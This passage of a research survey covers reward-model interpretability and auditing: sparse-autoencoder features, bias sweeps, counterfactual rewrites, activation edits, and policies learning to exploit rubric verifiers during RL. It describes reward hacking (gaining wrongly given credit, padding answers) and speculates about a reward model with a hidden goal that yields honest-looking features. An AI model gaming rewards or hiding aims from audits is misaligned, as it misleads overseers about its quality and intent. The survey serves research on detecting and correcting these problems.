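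The features also helped to repair data. Relabelling the LMArena examples where people had voted against refusals raised the trained reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37%, without reducing overall performance. SAFER's deletions had a much smaller effect, probably because SAFER started from datasets about safety, whereas LMArena contained a strong and systematic preference for harmful answers.

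Movva and colleagues point out that a feature may correlate with people's choices without causing them, and that a model can still learn it. If emoji predict approval in the data, a reward model trained on that data might reward emoji, but an auditor has to test the model to find out whether it does.

### Features that stay silent

Researchers usually describe a feature from passages that activated it, which can't show whether the feature stays inactive on other texts of the same kind. To test this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature.

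In an autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features were highly interpretable by a standard automated measure. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it, so flaws in the new passages did not explain the failures.

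If SARM's feature for harmful advice is inactive on a harmful answer, it subtracts nothing from the reward, and increasing the size of its weight won't help. TopK can also cause this, because it sets a feature to zero whenever 192 others are stronger.

Feature absorption complicates editing a reward model. A general feature such as "mathematics" may stay inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. A developer who lowers the weight of a general fraud feature might therefore not change how the model scores responses involving credit-card fraud, because a separate feature represents it.

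Features do better on average than these examples. In autoencoders with about 65,000 features, roughly SARM's size, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94. With a million features, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that depend on long passages, which together made up about half of all features at the smaller size. They also tested ordinary language models rather than reward models. SARM's features are meant to reflect the content of a whole answer, so they may be the kind that the test excluded.

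In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study reward models that reverse their preference when the input is paraphrased. They hypothesize that these models rely on features that predict people's choices but break easily, and they use sparse autoencoders to find those features.

### Completeness mistaken for quality

SAFER and the editing test in SARM both look for features that are more active in better answers. Better answers differ from worse ones in many ways, so such a feature may track something trivial. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, August 2026) examines this problem in reasoning tasks.

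Researchers took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning and trained an autoencoder on the activations that these answers produced in Llama-3.1-8B. The reward determined which answers counted as good, although Llama-3.1-8B was not itself a reward model. The researchers measured how well the autoencoder's features separated good from bad answers using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only those that individually distinguished good from bad answers.

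Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly detect whether a solution is complete, rather than whether its reasoning is good. 99% of the good answers contained a final answer in the expected box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the good answers were more than twice as long. A simple classifier using only the words of the text separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out answers. Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed answer together gave 0.70. The features' score of 0.79 was also inflated, because they were chosen for how well they separated the groups and then scored on that separation.

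Their experiments are small, with single runs, and the figure of 0.70 is quite uncertain. Still, SARM's features may have the same problem. Two of the three passages the paper prints for "calculations and programming" end in a boxed answer, so the feature may reward the box more than the calculation.

A defender of these methods can reply that completeness is a fair reason to prefer an answer, and that an auditor wants to know about it either way. If the reward model scores boxed answers higher, a feature for boxed answers is the correct finding, and only its name is wrong. Some methods also control for length, which is part of the problem. WIMHF includes it in its regression, and SAFER divides by it. But neither controls for whether an answer is finished, and a developer who relies on a misnamed feature will make the wrong edit.

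### Descriptions written by another model

Reading passages for 65,536 features by hand is impractical, so language models name the features. Examples in the papers show that these names can be imprecise. SARM's feature for "ethical considerations" activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A feature described as "guidance and support", which also has a positive weight, activates on a similar closing line. SARM takes its features only from the last token of an answer, so polite endings might earn reward directly. Readers can notice this from the passages, but not from the descriptions alone.

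In SAFER, the mismatch affects the method. Feature 11702 is active in text that warns against harm, and GPT-4o described it that way, but SAFER counts it as a sign of unsafe answers because it was more active in rejected ones. The feature evidently picks up needless refusals as well as justified ones, which may explain this. In one printed pair, a user asks for tips on a move in a video game, and the rejected answer refuses because the move is violent. In another, the chosen answer rightly declines to write an offensive stereotype, but the feature lowers the pair's safety score, so the pair is more likely to be deleted.

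Statistical checks on descriptions can be lenient. WIMHF keeps a description if a second language model, using only the description, can predict the feature's activity significantly better than chance on 300 pairs. With a correction for 32 tests, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation in the feature's activity. When Wang and colleagues reran each method once, the descriptions of WIMHF's features fitted new examples only loosely, and those of SARM's features fitted them even less well.

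The best evidence for automated descriptions comes from human evaluation. Shi and colleagues had humans and GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of 500 random features on a five-point scale. The two ratings were identical for over 80% of features and never differed by more than two points. Three outside researchers found all 47 of WIMHF's predictive features interpretable and 41 of them helpful. These results show that language models interpret the passages much as people do, but not that the passages represent everything the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues therefore recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading examples across the feature's full range.

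An intervention avoids the issue because its effect does not depend on the feature's label. For example, Shi and colleagues changed the scores by multiplying feature 3389 by five.

### Could features reveal a goal?

None of these experiments tests Hubinger's worry that a reward model might run a search of its own. The features found in them describe properties of the text, such as its topic, its tone or whether it refuses a request. A search would extend over several layers, in which the network represents possible outcomes, compares them and selects a score. An autoencoder on a single layer might show one of the intermediate results, but not the steps that connect them.

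SARM narrows down where such a process could be. Its final step is a weighted sum, which cannot search for anything, and information in the activations that the 192 features leave out cannot affect the score. SAFER's reward model lacks this restriction, because its upper layers can use everything in the activations, including what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But SARM still has 16 ordinary network layers below its features, and they do most of the computation behind the score. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, attaching the features at layer 7 instead of layer 14 lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 62.5 to 36.2, where guessing would give about 25. If those layers pursued a goal, they could activate the "ethical considerations" feature whenever a high score served that goal, and the weighted sum would look the same as in an honest model.

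A goal might also appear only in rare situations. Researchers describe features using passages from a test set, so a feature that responds to signs of real deployment might never activate on those passages and would be left without a description.

Researchers could fairly test whether features reveal a hidden aim by training a reward model to favour answers that serve one, then giving its features to auditors who do not know the aim. If the auditors found it, features would at least be useful for raising suspicions. But auditors who found no suspicious feature in another model still could not conclude that it had no hidden aim.

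## Finding and removing biases in a finished reward model

Anyone who can run a reward model can find many of its biases by scoring selected answers and looking for score differences unrelated to quality. Unlike attribute heads, experts and sparse autoencoders, this requires no extra training. A developer who can also read and change the network's activations can remove some of these biases.

### Scoring every one-word answer

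A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so it is feasible to score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including ArmoRM. Nine were in the top 20 on RewardBench.

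The results differed even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest and slurs, profanities and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code but also included "homosexuals".

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The ten models scored more than 7,000 topics. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model matched the human order about 65% of the time. The top-ranked topic was "Unconditional love" for five models,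 "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

Some of the differences from the human ranking are more worrying. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the unsafe answers that labellers reject, so a reward model learns to score the names themselves low. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Most of the models also ranked the Holocaust well above the bottom, whereas the visitors ranked it last.

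Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. The effect remained in five of the ten models for "greatest thing ever" and in eight for "worst thing ever". A few evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well whether the question asked for the greatest thing or the worst.

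Chatbots normally write much more than one word, so a bias found in one-word answers may not carry over to a policy trained on longer text. But the sweep let the researchers find biases they hadn't suspected beforehand, by reading the top and bottom of the list and noticing what was odd.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led much the same group to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two basic dimensions of value: agency, which covers individual goals (success, skill, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher.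 The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4). On average, the ten highest-ranked answers of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

The researchers found the same difference in the language models from which the reward models had started. They measured it in two ways, first by comparing the probabilities that each language model assigned to the words, and then by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi_2$ trained from a starting model $\pi_1$ satisfies

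$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula can be applied to any two language models, even if nobody trained one from the other. It then gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second.

The raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the token's average probability, $\tfrac12(\pi_1+\pi_2)\,(\log \pi_2 - \log \pi_1)$. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 in the first model to 0.4 in the second scores 0.25 × 1.39 ≈ 0.35. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom"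 also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families, using the same data and settings for each, and repeated the comparison with different sources and amounts of preference data. They report that the difference was repeatable and surprisingly durable. No labeller chose the preference for freedom over love, though it is not an error in the way that a preference for padding is. Developers who inspect only their preference data could not find it.

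### Why a single rewrite misleads

For longer answers, auditors need to know how much one attribute, such as a positive tone, changes the score. Comparing the average score of answers that have the attribute with the average of those that don't can mislead, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. If negative answers tend to contain more typos, for example, the difference includes the effect of the typos, and a reward model whose scores don't depend on tone could appear to reward a positive tone.

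A better test is counterfactual. It has a language model rewrite each answer to change only the attribute, then compares the scores before and after. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, almost always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. When they had answers rewritten to the opposite tone and back again, ArmoRM's scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have changed more than tone.

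Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with a second rewrite that changes the attribute back. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ be answer $y$ rewritten to have the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ the same answer rewritten to lack it. The estimated effect is then

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the attribute,}\\[2pt] R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has it.}\end{cases}$$

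Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so both have lost their typos. In this made-up example, a positive tone is worth 0.7 points and the absence of typos 0.8:

| | Original (with typos) | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer | 1.0 | 2.5 (positive) | 1.8 (negative) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Positive answer | 1.7 | 1.8 (negative) | 2.5 (positive) | −0.1 | 0.7 |

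With one rewrite, tone appears to have twice its true effect on the negative answer and a slightly harmful effect on the positive one. The two errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative answers and equally many typos in each group, but an auditor can't count on having such a dataset.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption fails easily for some attributes. For example, a rewriter usually lengthens an answer when making it more complex and shortens it when making it simpler. The change in length reverses along with the change in complexity, so the second rewrite does not cancel it. The estimate also depends on the instruction.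 An instruction to make an answer "more helpful" might lead the rewriter to add detail or to get to the point sooner, and the reward model could respond differently to each.

### Training a model to explain the scores

Each of these tests measures one attribute that someone has named. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) uses the results of such tests to train a language model that proposes the attributes itself. Given a prompt, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, the explainer lists specific behaviours that might account for the difference.

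The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generates many candidate explanations for each pair of answers. A rewriter tests each candidate by adding the behaviour described to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. In a second round of training, explanations that pass both tests are the preferred outputs, and an equal number of plausible explanations that failed are the rejected outputs. After training, the explainer can propose reasons for a new pair without running any tests.

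The researchers tried the method on three reward models. The table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests:

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer (Qwen3-8B), imitation only | 31.8% | 25.5% | 35.9% |
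| The same explainer after training on test results | 44.4% | 39.0% | 45.3% |

Feedback from the reward model lets an 8-billion-parameter explainer outperform its teacher model, GPT-4o. Still, more than half of the explainer's explanations fail at least one test, though passing every test is a stricter standard than agreeing with a human critique.

The tests use single rewrites, so they are open to the side effects that RATE was designed to cancel. Requiring an explanation to pass both tests gives some protection. If the rewriter always polishes the text, the polish will help an explanation pass the first test but make the second harder to pass. Length is a greater problem, since adding a behaviour usually makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter. If a reward model favours long answers, an explanation such as "gives a concrete example" could pass both tests because of length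 alone.

The researchers also use the explainer to repair the reward model. They collect its explanations for many pairs of answers and pick out those that seem unrelated to quality. Suppose one explanation is that the reward model favours answers that open by praising the question. The rewriter adds such praise to answers that people had rejected, and a filter checks that the answers people preferred are still better. The researchers then fine-tune the reward model on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Since the praise now appears in the rejected answers, relying on it raises the loss. They report better results on tests of reward hacking and little loss of general accuracy. But someone must still judge which behaviours have nothing to do with quality, and a mistake would train the reward model to ignore something useful.

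### Telling a weakness from chance

A rewrite or a few typos will always shift some scores, so an auditor needs to know whether a shift is systematic and whether it is large enough to matter. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for this statistically. For each preference pair, it computes the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer, $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, before and after such a change. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as damage even though the model still scores the preferred answer higher.

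If the disturbance had no systematic effect, a rise in confidence would be as likely as a fall of the same size. The test therefore flips the signs of the observed changes at random many times and counts how often the average fall is at least as large as the observed one. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With 1,000 pairs, an average fall of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would be highly significant ($t \approx 6.3$), but the effect would be small (0.2). The auditor decides in advance how large an effect is tolerable.

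Reward Auditor covers ten scenarios, including noisy prompts and stylistic changes to the answers. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so Zang and colleagues add a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues checked five reward models for previously documented biases and found two new ones. Three of the models come from the Skywork V2 series, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

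To test for length bias, the researchers took school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect solution with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The length of a correct solution should not affect how often it beats the incorrect one. For overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measured how much less often these beat an incorrect answer stated directly. For sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The "after" columns show the effect of an edit to the model's activations:

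| Reward model | Change in accuracy from padding (points), before | After | Loss of accuracy from hedging (points), before | After | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31% |

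The older model rewards padding, as the literature would suggest. The four newer ones penalise it so strongly that they sometimes score a wrong answer above a wordy right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. But on the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, all four gave longer answers higher scores on average. They apparently penalise padding in mathematical solutions but not length in general, so a single figure for "length bias" can be misleading.

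The first new bias concerns the order of options. In multiple-choice questions, every model's accuracy depended on whether the right answer was option A, B, C or D. DeBERTa favoured the last option. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the newer models were more accurate if the right one came first.

The other new bias is towards the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how probable an answer was under that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. Most correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers treat this as contamination of the reward, but the evidence is only correlational, and text that resembles a capable model's output may also be better. Rewriting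 answers to change their style but keep their content could help separate the effect of style from that of quality.

### Removing a direction from the activations

The edit in the "after" columns, which the paper calls mechanistic reward shaping, assumes that a bias corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. To find the direction for padding, the researchers run the reward model on padded and concise solutions, average the final-layer activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction $p$. They then remove some or all of an activation vector's component along $p$:

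$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it.

A toy model has two activations, with reward weights $w = (0.5,\,1)$. A padded answer has activations (4, 2) and a reward of 4.0, while a concise one has activations (1, 2) and a reward of 2.5. The two answers differ only in the first activation, so the direction to remove is $p = (1, 0)$. Removing it leaves activations of (0, 2) for both answers, and both rewards become 2.0.

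When the final score is a weighted sum of these activations, the edit is equivalent to changing the weights once, from $w$ to $w - \alpha(p^{\top}w)\,p$. It requires no retraining and adds no computation afterwards. It resembles the feature-weight edits in SARM, except that the direction comes from examples of a suspected bias instead of a sparse autoencoder. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty needs a verbosity head, and ODIN has to separate out length during training. The edit is also one of the closer matches to Hubinger's idea of feedback on internals, since a person supplies examples of a fault and the correction changes the model directly, though only after training.

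The hedging edit worked especially well. Edited models still scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one when they had originally ranked the direct answers correctly. When the original ranking was wrong, they scored the hedged version higher in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, up from two. The edit therefore removed a blanket penalty on hedging and made the scores reflect some of the model's own uncertainty.

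Other edits helped some reward models but not others. The researchers appended the words "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the level that scored highest correlated with the reward model's accuracy. Fully removing the related directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where those directions evidently carried useful information. Removing half ($\alpha = 0.5$) avoided this drop. The edit for option order cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left the spread for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged at about 7.6.

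The edits barely reduced general accuracy. Average scores on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit and did not change with the hedging edit. In a more realistic test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem. The length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points, because their scores for these solutions had hardly depended on length before the edit.

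### Why sycophancy resists

The same kind of edit failed for sycophancy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the direction for agreeing with the user lowered harmful agreement on one set of questions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered helpful agreement, where the user suggests the right answer to a question the model would otherwise get wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model, harmful agreement on mathematics questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

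The trade-off arises because the edit lowers an answer's reward by $\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(p^{\top}w)$, which depends only on how far the activations point along $p$. If they point equally far along $p$ whether the user is right or wrong, the edit subtracts the same amount when the answer agrees with a correct user as when it agrees with a mistaken one. An effective correction would need a direction that distinguishes the two cases, and the researchers could not find a clear one. A linear classifier trained to tell helpful from harmful agreement reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of classifier reached 0.84 to 1.00 when trained to tell padded from concise solutions.

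Fein and colleagues also place the bias towards model styles in the resistant group, because style is mixed up with content and may have several sources. Their evidence for this is weaker, since style does not look harder to remove than length by their linear classifier measure. The classifier detected style moderately well, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction lowered these to between 0.53 and 0.62, compared with 0.51 to 0.77 for length after the same step.

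### Biases that nobody looks for

Fein and colleagues had to choose a bias before they could collect examples of it. Automated searches need less guidance. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples and proposes superficial patterns as short expressions that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The method keeps the patterns that predict the label on two separate parts of the data, then edits them out of individual texts to see whether a trained classifier's prediction changes. In a task about contradictions between sentences, ten patterns had good statistical evidence in the data, and one classifier relied on nine of them and another on six. In a task about positive and negative reviews, no pattern passed the editing test. Finding a pattern in preference data is therefore poor evidence that a reward model uses it. For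 RewardBench 2, Ravuru and Srivastava report only patterns in the data and do not test a reward model.

Such a search finds only biases that the language model proposes. RewardExplainer is similarly limited because it describes differences between the answers it is given, and its early training includes GPT-4o's explanations and datasets built around known kinds of reward hacking. It may therefore be better at detecting familiar biases than new ones.

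The vocabulary sweep doesn't require anyone to suspect a bias first, but it is only practical for very short answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, which would take 190 days to score at 1,000 per second. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the score. It found ungrammatical strings with high scores, many of them containing emoji, but it tests only a tiny fraction of the possible answers and can miss biases that appear in the rest.

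A bias that depends on a combination of circumstances is especially easy to miss. Suppose a reward model favours one bank's products, but only in answers to users who mention a mortgage. Scoring one-word answers would not reveal this, and a test of the bank's name averaged over thousands of ordinary prompts would show almost no effect. An auditor who suspected the bias could confirm it with a few dozen rewrites, but would first need a reason to test prompts that mention mortgages.

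## What happens when a model is trained against an inspectable reward

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed sets of answers. But during training, the policy keeps producing new answers, and whatever raises the reward becomes more common. An error in the reward model that hardly matters on a test set can therefore dominate training.

Suppose no answer meets a criterion yet, and the verifier wrongly credits only the answers that end with a stock phrase. If 2% of answers end that way, the verifier is right 98% of the time, and a developer who reads 50 verdicts will probably see one mistake or none. But with 16 answers per prompt, 28% of GRPO's groups contain at least one answer with the phrase. If exactly one answer has it and the group's rewards are otherwise tied, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. Training makes the phrase more common, and once 60%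 of answers end with it, the verifier is right only 40% of the time, even though the criterion reads as well as it did at the start.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this effect in a study published in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. A gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's therefore reflects differences in judging.

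Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k} .$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the credit for criterion $k$ is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If three new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

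With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

The rise in the error rate among new credits is more informative than its level, because the rate would be above zero even if the policy learned nothing. Borderline criteria can gain or lose credit between checkpoints by chance, and verifiers are more likely to misjudge them. But part of the rise could come from real improvements running out, which leaves errors as a larger share of the new credits.

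HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, provides some independent evidence that the policy got worse. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper gives a quarter). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. So even the weaker verifier produced a better policy than the untrained one on this test, but training went on too long.

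The panel also makes mistakes. When the team compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect). GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the errors attributed to it may be the panel's.

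### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

The team used language models to describe all 53,447 wrongly credited cases and sort them into three groups. An illustrative criterion is "recommends 150 minutes of exercise a week and a low-salt diet".

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer recommends the exercise but never mentions diet, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer recommends following the usual guidelines, and the verifier fills in the 150 minutes and the low-salt diet itself.
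- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer recommends a "balanced diet", and the verifier accepts this as a low-salt diet.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. Testing one fact per criterion, as the authoring guide for *GIM* requires, would prevent many of the partial-credit errors. The prompt in this study already told the verifier to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so instructions alone are not enough. The other two kinds are harder to prevent by rewriting criteria, because they depend on how strictly the verifier reads an answer.

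### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, had the policy write ten answers, and calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalization gap is the average difference per token:

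$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \text{rubric}).$$

If a token's average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. In the medical runs with that verifier, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the verifier's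 reward peaked.

The signal also misses anything the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, while the answers got worse in other ways.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To measure those other ways, the team had the three panel models compare answers from the trained and original policies on 500 medical prompts. The trained policy came from the run with the strong verifier. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts:

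| Quality | Medical prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics reward what an answer contains more than they penalise what it should avoid, because it is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. In their medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, and only 8.6% was on criteria that require accuracy or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind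 fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. But the share of claims that were false hardly varied with how many "presence" criteria an answer met, so the policy may have been making more claims of the same reliability. This evidence is correlational, and the team did not test whether adding negative criteria would help. HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, but the team used them only for evaluation, so the smaller decline on HealthBench prompts does not show that training on such rubrics produces better policies.

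The judges without the rubric were not neutral either. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer the trained policy had learned to write. The comparison used no human judges, and the team trained only one policy per setting, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the result.

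A more accurate verifier reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in both subjects. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Fixing the remaining decline probably requires a better rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from this result and studies a different possible cause, the weighted sum, in which minor facts can outweigh a serious mistake.

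### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

In ordinary training, developers don't know which biases a verifier has or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, planted known biases instead. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

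$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

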